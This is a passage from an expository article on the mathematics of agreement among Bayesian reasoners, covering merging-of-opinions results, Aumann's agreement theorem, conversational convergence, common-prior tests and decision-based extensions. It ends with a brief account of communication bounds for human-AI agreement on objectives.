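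If 70 per cent of the studies report success, Ines multiplies her odds by about 9,900 and becomes almost certain that the drug works. That rate is outside Omar's range, so he concludes that the studies are uninformative and stays at 2/3. At 72 per cent, Omar becomes almost certain and Ines stays at 1/3. Whatever the rate, they end up at least about a third apart. Before reading any of the studies, each is nearly sure of learning the truth and nearly sure that the other will not.

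The sharp cutoffs of these ranges are artificial, but people can reasonably question evidence that looks strange. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, for any model in which people know how reliable their signals are, an arbitrarily small doubt about that reliability can produce lasting disagreement, though not every small doubt does. In their main example, agreement fails if the probability people assign to a reliability declines slowly with its distance from the expected one, but holds if that probability declines as fast as in a normal distribution. They also prove that when the doubt is small enough, people's beliefs come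 very close together and stay close for a long time before moving apart.

A person's other beliefs can also affect how they interpret evidence. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts forecast an election in which each of two parties has two possible candidates. The first expert gives Party A a 42 per cent chance of winning and the second gives it 58 per cent. When they learn who won the primaries, the first expert thinks that Party A has chosen its weaker candidate and Party B its stronger one, and lowers her forecast to 33 per cent. The second agrees about Party B but thinks that Party A has also chosen its stronger candidate, and raises his forecast to 67 per cent. Neither has made a mistake. The first expert considered the news 0.7 times as likely if Party A was going to win as if it was going to lose, while the second considered it about 1.4 times as likely. In general,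 evidence drives two people further apart in this way exactly when it counts against a claim for the person who already doubts it more and in favour of it for the other. In this example, the disagreement will end when the experts learn the election result.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule assumes that people become certain of what they have observed. Often they do not. Suppose the cook drops her egg into murky water and is only 80 per cent sure that it floated. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, set out as follows:

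new P(H) = Σ old P(H given E) × new P(E)

The sum runs over the possible observations E. The cook's probability that the egg is rotten would be 0.5 if she were sure it floated and about 0.01 if she were sure it sank. Her new probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.4.

Whether opinions merge under Jeffrey's rule depends on how uncertain experience changes people's probabilities. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, distinguishes hard shifts, where the evidence is uncertain but solid, from soft shifts, where it is fluid. With a hard shift, everyone who glimpses an egg in water ends up 80 per cent sure that it floated, whatever they thought before. With a soft shift, the new probability also depends on the old one. The glimpse might multiply each person's odds by four, taking one person from 0.2 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.8.

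Huttegger proves that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem extends to hard shifts under some further conditions, which Stewart and Nielsen describe. One is that people expect their future probabilities, on average, to equal their present ones. Another is that events someone now thinks extremely unlikely do not become probable merely because evidence has been coming in for a long time.

Merging generally fails for soft shifts. Suppose, for example, that people keep studying a blurred photograph and learn less from each look than from the one before. The first look multiplies their odds by 2, the next by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root of 2, and so on. All the looks together multiply the odds by only 4. Two people who start at 0.2 and 0.8 will approach 0.50 and 0.94, as Ines and Omar did.

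### One observation, two unknowns

Some evidence cannot settle a question, however much of it there is. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of someone who hears only the results of coin tosses. The results can show whether the coin favours heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Statisticians call this a failure of identification.

The problem is harder to notice when the evidence bears on the question but also on another one. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2017) gives an example in which growth is sluggish after a government stimulus. One economist concludes that stimulus does not work, and another that the economy was in worse shape than anyone had thought. Both accept the figures, but growth depends on both the stimulus and the state of the economy, and the figures do not separate their effects.

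Their model resembles this case. A kitchen receives one egg a day from each of two farms, North and South. At a good farm 80 per cent of eggs are sound, and at a bad farm 20 per cent are. The kitchen staff learn how many of the day's two eggs were sound, but not which farm each came from. Gil thinks there is a 0.6 chance that North is good and a 0.4 chance that South is. Hana thinks the chances are 0.4 for North and 0.6 for South.

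Two sound eggs raise everyone's opinion of both farms, and two rotten eggs lower it. When exactly one egg is sound, Gil assumes that it probably came from North, so his probability that North is good rises to 0.63 and his probability that South is good falls to 0.37. Hana makes the opposite changes. If only one farm is good, exactly one egg is sound on 68 per cent of days. Loh and Phelan prove that in a symmetrical case like this one, Gil will then become certain that North is good and South is bad, and Hana will become certain of the reverse. If both farms are good or both are bad, Gil and Hana will learn the truth.

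This result depends on a shortcut Gil and Hana take. Each remembers one probability per farm and treats the farms as independent every morning. A perfect Bayesian would keep a probability for each combination, such as "North good, South bad". Twenty farms would have more than a million combinations, which is why Loh and Phelan think the shortcut is realistic.

Perfect Bayesians would do better here, but they would still disagree. "Only North is good" and "only South is good" predict the same counts, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. Under Gil's prior, that ratio is 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.4, or 9 to 4. If only one farm is good, a perfect Bayesian with Gil's prior would end up 69 per cent sure that it was North, and one with Hana's prior 31 per cent sure.

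If the farms' rates differed at all, the two hypotheses would predict different counts and perfect Bayesians would learn which was true, but people who take the shortcut might not. Loh and Phelan checked the possible combinations of rates numerically and found that for about 27 per cent of them, some starting opinions can lead such people to become certain of something false.

### How unusual these failures are

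Defenders of the merging theorems can reply that these failures require strange priors or permanent doubts about the evidence, and for simple repeated processes this is a good defence. Belot describes a 1963 result by the statistician David Freedman about processes with finitely many possible outcomes and fixed chances, such as throws of a die. A Bayesian will almost surely learn the true chances if their prior gives some probability to every range of values around them, however narrow, as typical priors do. Even Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is reasonable when everyone agrees that the observations are independent and come from one process with a few unknown quantities.

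The defence is weaker for more complicated problems. Freedman's results imply that if the process has infinitely many possible outcomes, a typical prior fails to find the truth for typical hypotheses, even if it gives some probability to every region of the hypothesis space. ("Typical" here means all but a topologically negligible set.) Some priors always succeed on this problem, but someone has to choose them with care.

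Real people do not draw their priors at random. They have similar senses and often similar schooling, so they may agree far more than the random pairs in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*. Much of their later agreement would then come from what they already had in common rather than from Bayes' rule. The paper calls for theories of learning that start from evidence about how people form beliefs.

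Persistent doubt about the evidence is probably the more common problem in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues mention economists who read the same estimate of how much people influence their peers. Those who expected a small effect are more likely to distrust the data or the method. More estimates produced in the same way would not necessarily bring the economists to agree.

### Certainty of success

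Belot objects instead that Bayesians are certain in advance that they will succeed. He imagines a Bayesian who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually repeats the same block forever. Any finite record is compatible with both answers. The Bayesian is open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuations would bring the probability of repetition to at least one half and others would bring it below one half.

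One can then construct a sequence that makes this Bayesian keep changing their mind forever. It takes digits from a repeating sequence until the Bayesian's probability that the whole sequence repeats reaches one half, then takes digits from a sequence that never repeats until that probability falls below one half, then switches back, and so on. Belot proves that for an open-minded prior such sequences are typical in the topological sense. Yet the Bayesian must give probability zero to being shown one. In his view, a theory of rationality should not require people to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

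In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger replies that the problem largely disappears if we take the convergence theorems to be about a very large but finite number of observations. This reading suits real disputes, where evidence is always finite. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reject the topological standard as self-defeating, because it requires extreme prior opinions about, for example, long-run frequencies. They think modesty means letting new facts resolve disputes with one's rivals. Nielsen and Stewart ask which priors and how much evidence are needed before new facts could be expected to resolve such disputes.

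Bayesians can also escape the complaint by giving up countable additivity. They can then rationally doubt their own success, but they can no longer rely on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, whose proof requires countable additivity.

### Conditions for a similar theorem about values

A merging theorem for values would have to treat a claim about what is good as a hypothesis that people can believe to a greater or lesser degree. It would need at least these conditions:

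- People share a stream of experiences that are evidence about what is good, and not only about other facts. Moral intuitions are one candidate.
- Nobody gives probability zero to anything about values, or about the experiences to come, that someone else thinks possible.
- People agree closely on how likely each experience would be if a given claim about value were true, and further evidence can remove any remaining doubts about this.
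- They are certain of what they have experienced, or their uncertain experiences leave them with the same probabilities for what it was.
- Rival claims about value predict different experiences, and the evidence can separate differences in values from differences in factual beliefs. Ben's votes against the dam, for example, do not reveal whether he loves the valley or believes that a rare orchid grows there.
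- People's final values change when their beliefs about what is good change. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this, since in Savage's model it leaves utilities as they were.
- All this happens quickly enough to affect the decisions that people actually face.

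## Aumann's theorem: common knowledge and agreement in belief

In Aumann's theorem, people share a prior but see different evidence, which reverses the set-up of the merging theorems. Two doctors who trained together, for example, might examine the same patient on different days and form different opinions. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if their opinions are common knowledge, the opinions must be equal, even if neither doctor knows what the other saw. The theorem rules out certain combinations of opinions at a single moment, without requiring a long run of evidence.

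### A card game

A dealer draws one card from a pack of four, numbered 1 to 4. Cards 1 and 4 are red, and cards 2 and 3 are black. The dealer privately tells Ann whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and privately tells Ben whether it is 4. Both know what kind of hint the other gets. The card is in fact 1, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is red. (Aumann used the same example without the cards.)

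Each card is a state. Ann's hint divides the states into two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and she learns which group contains the true one. Economists call such a division an information partition. Ben's partition is {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Their common prior gives each card a probability of 1/4. Each person's posterior for an event A is then

posterior = p(A and G) / p(G)

where G is the group that the person knows to contain the true state, and p is the common prior. One of the two cards in Ann's group is red, so her posterior for red is 1/2. One of the three cards in Ben's group is red, so his is 1/3.

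A partition can describe what people know only if they draw every conclusion their information allows. Suppose the dealer said "high" for high cards and kept silent for low ones. A careful player would infer from silence that the card was low, but a careless one might not, and no partition would describe what the careless player knows. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) extends the theory to people who make such errors. Whether they still reach consensus depends on which errors they make.

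### What makes something common knowledge

Ann knows that Ben's posterior is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 whether the card was 1 or 2. Ben knows that Ann's posterior is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 after either hint. So their posteriors differ even though each knows the other's.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ben's posterior is not common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the card could be 3. If it is, Ann has heard "high" and thinks the card might be 4, in which case Ben would be certain of red. So Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his posterior is 1/3.

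The same kind of reasoning gives a general test for common knowledge. We start with the true state. Then we add every state that Ann can't distinguish from it, then every state that Ben can't distinguish from any of those, and continue in turn until there is nothing left to add. In the card game, the set grows from {1} to {1, 2}, then to {1, 2, 3}, and finally to all four cards. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the final set, which we call S.

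The sets S built from each possible state also form a partition, called the finest common coarsening of Ann's and Ben's partitions. It is the most detailed division that keeps two states together whenever at least one of them cannot tell those states apart. In the card game it has only one group, so something is common knowledge only if it is true of all four cards. Ann's posterior is common knowledge because it is 1/2 for every card, but Ben's posterior of 1/3 is not, because it doesn't hold for every card.

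A public statement can create common knowledge even when everyone already knows it is true. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, illustrates this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. In the simplest version, two children both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Their teacher says aloud that at least one forehead is muddy and asks who can tell that their own is. Neither can at first, but each then reasons that the other would have answered if they had seen a clean forehead, so both can answer when the teacher asks again.

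### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is a and Ben's is b. The set S consists of whole groups from Ann's partition, and her posterior is a in every one of them. So for each such group G,

p(A and G) = a × p(G)

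Adding these equations over all of Ann's groups in S gives p(A and S) = a × p(S). S is also made up of whole groups from Ben's partition, so the same steps give p(A and S) = b × p(S), and therefore a = b.

Both posteriors equal the probability that someone would assign to A if they knew only what was common knowledge. The common prior matters because the same p appears in both sums. If Ben had a different prior, his sum would give A's probability under that prior, which need not equal a. The proof also works for the expected value of any quantity that varies from state to state, such as tomorrow's rainfall.

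Aumann assumes that the partitions themselves are common knowledge. He argues that this assumption does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it.

Small departures from the theorem's conditions allow only small disagreements. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that posteriors must be close if people are nearly certain of them, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on. Ziv Hellman later proved a similar result for people whose priors are almost the same.

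Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. He thought this might be evidence against the assumption of a common prior, but he also noted that these people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### How a conversation leads to agreement

The theorem applies once posteriors are common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* how people can make their posteriors common knowledge by talking. Two people with a common prior and finite partitions take turns announcing their current posteriors, and each updates on what the other announces. After finitely many announcements they agree, without ever mentioning their evidence.

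In the card game, Ann speaks first. The last column of the table lists the cards that an outsider with no hint would still think possible.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Cards still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/2 | nothing, since she would say this for any card | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ben: 1/3 | card 4, since he would have said 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ann: 1/2 | card 3, since she would have said 0 | 1, 2 |
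| Ben: 1/2 | nothing | 1, 2 |

Ben learns nothing from Ann's first announcement. Ann learns nothing about the card from his reply either, because she already knew it wasn't 4. But if the card had been 3, she would not have known whether it was 3 or 4, and she would have learned from his reply that it was 3, which is black. So when she says 1/2 again, Ben learns that the card is not 3 and changes his posterior to 1/2. It is now common knowledge that the card is 1 or 2 and that both posteriors are 1/2.

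The same reasoning shows why every such conversation ends. Each informative announcement removes at least one of the finitely many states in the last column, so eventually announcements stop removing states. Each person's announcement would then be the same in every remaining state. This makes both posteriors common knowledge, so they are equal.

With more cards, the players can repeat different estimates for several rounds before they agree. Suppose there are nine cards, of which 1, 5 and 9 are red. Ann learns whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Ben learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. If the card is 1, Ann says 1/3 and Ben says 1/4, they both repeat these estimates, Ann says 1/3 a third time, and then Ben says 1/3. Ben's first reply rules out card 9, and the next three announcements rule out 7 and 8, then 5 and 6, and then 4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that players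 can repeat different estimates for any number of steps before suddenly agreeing.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a conversation between perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The only exception is that if one person claims to be certain, the other must agree immediately. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice, which looks like agreement, and then both move to 3/4. So a transcript of a long quarrel can't prove that the people in it were irrational or lacked a common prior. But the proof works by choosing partitions to fit the transcript, and it gives no reason to think that many real quarrels arise this way.

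### Agreeing without sharing what one knows

In the card game, Ann and Ben end with the same posterior as if they had told each other their hints. This doesn't always happen. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Whatever they roll, each assigns a probability of 1/6 to a match. These posteriors are common knowledge from the start, so announcing them changes nothing. If Alice and Bob told each other their numbers, they would know the answer.

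Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare. If the prior probabilities are drawn at random, with probability one the first exchange of posteriors gives people the same answer as sharing all their information would. This is because different evidence almost always leads to slightly different posteriors, so people can work out each other's evidence from the exact posteriors. Suppose the dice are slightly loaded, with probabilities running from 16.4 per cent for a one to 17.0 per cent for a six. If Alice announces 17.0 per cent, Bob can tell that she rolled a six.

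This depends on people announcing very precise numbers and knowing exactly how each piece of evidence would have affected the other person's estimate. If Alice rounded to the nearest per cent, Bob could no longer tell a six from a five. In practice, people who agree after exchanging only opinions may often have useful evidence they haven't shared.

Another example in the review involves people who don't know whether their evidence overlaps. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. If both see heads, each is 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. They already agree, but when they tell each other how sure they are, both rise to about 94 per cent. If they had also said which toss they saw, they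 would have ended at 90 per cent if it was the same toss and at about 99 per cent if the tosses were different.

### How much talk is needed

A conversation that must end could still be impossibly long. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that the number of messages that is enough for people to agree doesn't depend on how much they know. Aaronson had expected to prove that people with a lot of private information would need to talk for a very long time.

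Suppose Ann and Ben want their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to be within ε of each other, and will accept a probability δ of failing. If they take turns to announce their estimates, they will reach this point after at most

1 / (δε²)

messages. To be within 0.25 of each other with a probability of at least 0.75, they need at most 64 messages. To be within 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.9, they need at most 1,000. They may move apart again later.

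The proof follows the average square of their estimates. Let a be Ann's announcement and b be Ben's estimate after hearing it. Averaging over all states with the common prior,

average of b² − average of a² = average of (b − a)²

This holds because Ben's estimates average to Ann's announcement across all the states in which she would make it. In the four-card game, she first announces 1/2 whatever the card is. Ben's estimate is then 1/3 for three of the cards and 1 for the fourth, an average of 1/2. The average squared estimate rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and Ann's next estimate raises it to 3/8.

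As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is greater than δε², so each message raises the average square by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average square can't exceed 1, which gives the limit on the number of messages.

Aaronson also makes the stronger claim that if Alice tells Bob her estimate is 90 per cent, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, even if he has just said 5 per cent. The card game is a counterexample, since Ann says 1/2 and knows that Ben will reply 1/3. The claim does hold for an outsider who knows only what Ann announced, and that is enough to establish the limit on messages. In his 2015 talk, Aaronson concluded that rational opponents should repeatedly leapfrog each other instead of staying on their own sides, but in the nine-card game Ann's estimate is never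 below Ben's.

Ann and Ben can each say only whether their own estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an imaginary listener, who shares their prior and hears everything they say but has no private information. The number of messages needed is still at most a constant multiple of 1/(δε²), though Aaronson's proof gives a large constant. He also extends the result to larger groups in which people talk only to their neighbours.

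The probability δ comes from the common prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the true situation could be one in which agreement takes much longer.

Calculating the messages is harder. If the relevant facts amount to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a perfect Bayesian needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Aaronson therefore considers people who can only work out the quantity of interest in any one state and draw random states from the posterior that either person would have after receiving a given piece of private information. They use these samples to estimate averages.

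When an estimate lies very close to the boundary between two possible messages, a tiny sampling error can change which one is sent. Aaronson has both people add a little random noise to every announcement, which hides small errors. Even someone who knew all their private information and read the whole transcript could then barely tell them from perfect Bayesians who add the same noise. The number of sampling steps doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that is already about 262,000 when ε and δ are both 0.25. Aaronson accepts that this is not practical, but he concludes that neither communication nor computation is the main obstacle to agreement, and that the common prior is the assumption to question.

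### Testing for a common prior with bets

If two people's posteriors for some event differ and are common knowledge, they have no common prior. But people can lack a common prior even if no such event exists. In the 1990s, economists found a condition on bets that covers these cases too. Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, credits this result to Morris, to Feinberg, and to Bonanno and Nehring.

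A bet here lists what each person would gain or lose in each state, and these amounts add up to zero in every state. If there are finitely many states and S contains all of them, then a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain.

Paula and Quinn's bets on the coin fail this test because each expected to gain a dollar per toss. If those expectations are common knowledge, the two can't have a common prior.

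One half of the proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose Ann and Ben have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet. Ann expects to gain in each of her groups in S, so her average gain over S is positive. Ben's average gain is positive for the same reason. But their gains add up to zero in every state, so their averages must also add up to zero, which is a contradiction.

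The other half starts with all the priors that could have led to Ann's present beliefs. In the card game, she could have started with any probability for a low card, as long as she thought 1 and 2 equally likely and 3 and 4 equally likely. Ben has a similar set of possible priors. If no prior belongs to both sets, a flat surface can separate them, by a standard theorem in geometry. The numbers that define this surface can serve as the payoffs of a bet that Ann expects to win and Ben expects her to lose.

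The result defines a common prior in terms of people's present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. It does not require that there was ever a time when they had no private information and held the same beliefs.

Samet gives another test that uses only present beliefs. Ben's posterior for red is 1/3, and Ann expects it to be 1/3. Ben's expectation of her expectation is 4/9, because he thinks the card might be 3, in which case she would expect 2/3. The next two expectations are 4/9 and 13/27, and the sequence approaches 1/2. If we start with Ann's posterior, every number is 1/2. Samet proves that a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all such sequences approach the same number, whatever order the people are taken in. That number is the quantity's expected value under the common prior, which is 1/2 for red.

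### What the two people agree about

Under Aumann's theorem, two people agree on the probability of an event or the expected value of a quantity only when both are estimating the same one. Suppose Ann and Ben from the dam example have a common prior, and it becomes common knowledge that their posterior probabilities for a flood are both 0.6. If they also know each other's utilities, they will agree that the dam is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to Ann and 6 − 12 = −6 to Ben, who minds losing the valley more, but they will still vote differently.

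When Ann and Ben each estimate their own utility, they are estimating different quantities, so the theorem does not imply that their estimates are equal. If they had the same utility function, they would be estimating the same quantity when they evaluated the dam, and common knowledge of their estimates would make the estimates equal.

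## Agreement theorems for decisions and objectives

Aumann's theorem covers probabilities and expected values, but people mostly argue about what to do. Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 independently extended it to decisions of any kind, such as whether to operate on a patient or whom to arrest for a murder. Decisions depend on what people want as well as what they believe, so this extension comes closer than Aumann's theorem to a result about values.

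### The theorem of Cave and Bacharach

Cave and Bacharach describe a person by a decision function d. For any set of states E, d(E) is what the person would do if they knew only that the true state was in E.

They assume that people are like-minded, meaning that everyone has the same decision function, so any two people with the same information would do the same thing. They also assume the sure-thing principle, which Savage illustrated with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy now, without knowing who will win. In terms of the decision function, if d(E) = x and d(F) = x, and E and F have no states in common, then d(E or F) = x. The same holds for any number of non-overlapping sets.

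*Agreeing to disagree with generalised decision functions* (Tarbush, 2011) states the result that if two like-minded people have decision functions that satisfy the sure-thing principle, and it is common knowledge that one does x and the other does y, then x and y are the same.

People who maximise expected utility satisfy the sure-thing principle, as long as they break ties in a fixed way. The expected utility of an act given "E or F" is a weighted average of its expected utilities given E and given F, so an act that is best given E and best given F is also best given "E or F".

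In the card game from the last section, cards 1 and 4 are red, Ann hears whether the card is low or high, and Ben hears whether it is 4. Suppose each can bet a dollar on red at even odds, and does so whenever their probability for red is at least one half. If the card is 1, Ann bets and Ben refuses. Their decisions can differ because Ben's refusal is not yet common knowledge.

If Ann and Ben take turns announcing only their decisions, each learns the same things as when they announced probabilities. Ann says she will bet, Ben says he won't, Ann says again that she will, and Ben then decides to bet too.

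### The step that needs a shared decision function

The proof is shorter than Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann does x and Ben does y, and let S again be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves possible. S consists of whole groups from Ann's partition, and she does x in all of them, so d(G) = x for each such group G. These groups do not overlap, so d(S) = x by the sure-thing principle. S also consists of whole groups from Ben's partition, so the same reasoning gives d(S) = y. Since d is a function, x = y.

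The last step works only if Ann and Ben have the same decision function. If hers is a and his is b, the argument proves only that a(S) = x and b(S) = y. Each would keep their current decision if they knew only what was common knowledge, but x and y could still differ. In Aumann's proof, the common prior gives them the same decision function.

### What like-mindedness assumes

A common prior does not make people like-minded, because their decisions also depend on their utilities. Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, calls it essential that the two people have the same interests, since otherwise neither could infer from the other's decision what their own should be. His example is two doctors who treat the patient's interest as their own.

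Savage's theorem shows how strong an assumption like-mindedness is. If Ann and Ben would make the same choice between any two acts, including acts that nobody will ever offer them, and their preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, then they already have the same prior and the same values. Cave and Bacharach's theorem assumes like-mindedness, so it cannot explain how Ann and Ben came to share that prior and those values.

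A case with two utility functions shows what happens without this assumption. Lena and Marc jointly own a lame horse. An operation would either cure it or kill it. Both have read the same vet's report and put the chance of a cure at 0.8. Both give a healthy horse a utility of 10 and a dead one 0, but Lena gives a lame horse 6 and Marc gives it 9.

| | Value of operating | Value of not operating | Decision |
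|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 6 | operate |
| Marc | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 9 | don't operate |

Lena and Marc share a prior and the same information. If they also know each other's utilities, their decisions are common knowledge and still differ. Announcing the decisions changes nothing, because each could have predicted what the other would say. Both satisfy the sure-thing principle and, as Aumann's theorem requires, both put the chance of a cure at 0.8, but they aren't like-minded.

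New evidence could still bring them to the same decision. They disagree only when the chance of a cure is between 0.6 and 0.9, so a scan that raised it to 0.95 would persuade Marc to operate. Lena can also learn from Marc despite their different values. If Marc alone has seen the scan and now wants to operate, she can infer that he puts the chance of a cure above 0.9.

People can be like-minded about a single decision by coincidence. Suppose Lena and Marc are deciding whether to operate on a lame horse, and both assign a utility of 10 to a cure and 0 to a failed operation. Lena assigns 5 to leaving the horse lame and starts with a 0.5 probability of a cure, while Marc assigns 8 and starts with a probability of 0.8. Both are therefore undecided at first. If they agree on the likelihoods, any evidence in favour of a cure will make both want to operate, and any evidence against it will make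 both refuse. An observer who saw them agree after every report from the vet might think they had the same values, although their priors and utility functions differ.

Samet makes the same point about one person at two times. The businessman can rely on what he would decide after the election only if his preferences stay the same until then. A woman of thirty who knows that she will want a quiet life at seventy, whatever she learns in the meantime, has no reason to want one now. The sure-thing principle therefore supports following one's better-informed future self only when that self still wants the same things.

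### Decisions that nobody could face

Savage did not make the sure-thing principle itself one of his axioms, because he lacked the formal theory of knowledge that this would have required. Cave and Bacharach could use Aumann's partitions, but Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum argued in 1990 that partitions cannot properly express the theorem's assumptions.

*Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush, 2013) explains their two objections, which the card game illustrates. The proof uses d(S), Ann's decision when all four cards are possible, but she is never in that position because she always hears whether the card is low or high. Like-mindedness also requires her to have a decision for Ben's group {1, 2, 3}, although no hint she could receive would tell her only that the card is not 4.

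A partition model cannot represent Ann imagining that she knows strictly less than she does. As Samet (2010) points out in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, nobody in such a model knows strictly less in one state than in another. If Ann knows in one state that the card is low, and does not know it in a second state, then in the second state she knows that she does not know it, which is something she does not know in the first.

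Tarbush's 2011 paper gives an example of the trouble this causes. Ivan looks at a coin in a box while Judy watches him. She can't see the coin, but she knows that he knows which side is up. To represent an Ivan who has not looked, we might merge his two groups, "heads" and "tails", into one. Judy knows that Ivan knows which side is up in both states, so Ivan still knows this about her after the merge. He would then know that Judy knows that he knows which side is up, while not knowing which side is up, which is impossible.

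These objections matter less if people's decision functions come from maximising expected utility, because a prior and a utility function determine the best act for every set of states with positive probability, even a set that never describes what anyone knows.

### Repairs by Samet and Tarbush

Moses and Nachum proposed their own repair, in which decisions depend only on relevant information. Tarbush objects that it is not always obvious how to define relevance so that their conditions hold. The repair also needs a stronger sure-thing principle that covers overlapping sets, and reasonable people can violate it. In the card game, someone who bets when red has a probability of at least one half would bet if they knew the card was 1 or 2, or if they knew it was 1 or 3, but not if they knew only that it was 1, 2 or 3, because the probability of red would then be 1/3.

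Samet's 2010 repair compares two people in the same state instead of one person in two states. He illustrates it with a story that Aumann credited to Bacharach. Two detectives, Alice and Bob, trained at the same police academy. They collect evidence together until Bob goes home at five, and Alice keeps working. Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does. If he also knows what she has decided, he should decide the same, because he would have reached her decision with her evidence. Samet calls this the interpersonal sure-thing principle.

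The principle applies only when one person knows that the other knows at least as much. This never happens in the card game, so Samet adds an assumption about a third detective, E. P. Dummy, who gets all his information from television, so that everyone else always knows at least as much as he does. Samet assumes that Dummy could make decisions that, together with Alice's and Bob's, satisfy the principle.

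The proof gives Dummy exactly the information that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If their decisions are common knowledge, he knows both decisions, and he knows that Alice and Bob each know at least as much as he does. By the principle, his decision must match both Alice's and Bob's, so theirs must match each other. Lena and Marc do not satisfy Samet's assumption, because a third person with the same information would have to copy both Lena's decision to operate and Marc's decision not to.

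In his 2022 paper, Samet proves that an extended sure-thing principle holds exactly when people cannot agree to disagree, that is, when they cannot have common knowledge of different decisions. Suppose Ann would make the same decision in several situations in which she knows different things, so her decision seems to depend only on what she knows in all of them. Suppose the same is true of Ben, and what he knows in all of his situations is exactly what Ann knows in all of hers. The extended principle then requires Ann and Ben to make the same decision. Anyone who accepts that Lena and Marc can agree to disagree must therefore reject the extended principle for them.

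Tarbush's 2013 repair adds imaginary states in which one person knows less than they actually do, while everyone else's information stays the same. Ann's decision function then has to cover only her own groups and their combinations, which are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and the whole pack. Ben's has to cover {1, 2, 3}, {4} and the whole pack. They are like-minded if they would make the same decision for every set that both functions cover. In the card game, this means only that they would do the same thing if neither had received a hint. Tarbush published a peer-reviewed version as *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* (2016).

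This requirement is much weaker than having the same decision function for every set of states. But Lena and Marc still fail to meet it, because they have the same information and would do different things with it.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2026) applies agreement theorems to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. The model has N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. For each objective j, a function fⱼ gives each of D possible situations a score between 0 and 1. The agents may be unsure which situation they are in.

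Each agent has its own prior and information. The agents exchange messages, such as ratings, until they approximately agree on every objective, meaning that any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

Unlike Aumann, Nayebi does not assume a common prior. In his method, the agents first talk until their posteriors could have come from a common prior. They then use Aaronson's method to bring their estimates together. The table gives his main bounds, leaving out constant factors. The quantity ν is twice the total variation distance between two agents' priors.

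| Bound | Methods it applies to | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | all methods | M N² log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower | methods that leave posteriors no further apart than the priors were | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Lower | methods that first establish a common prior in a particular way, and in which each bit has a limited effect on beliefs | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Upper | Nayebi's own method | M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

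The lower bounds are for the worst case, meaning that for some objectives and priors, no method of the given kind can do better than these bounds. The upper bound still holds if agents can report only whether their estimate is high, medium or low.

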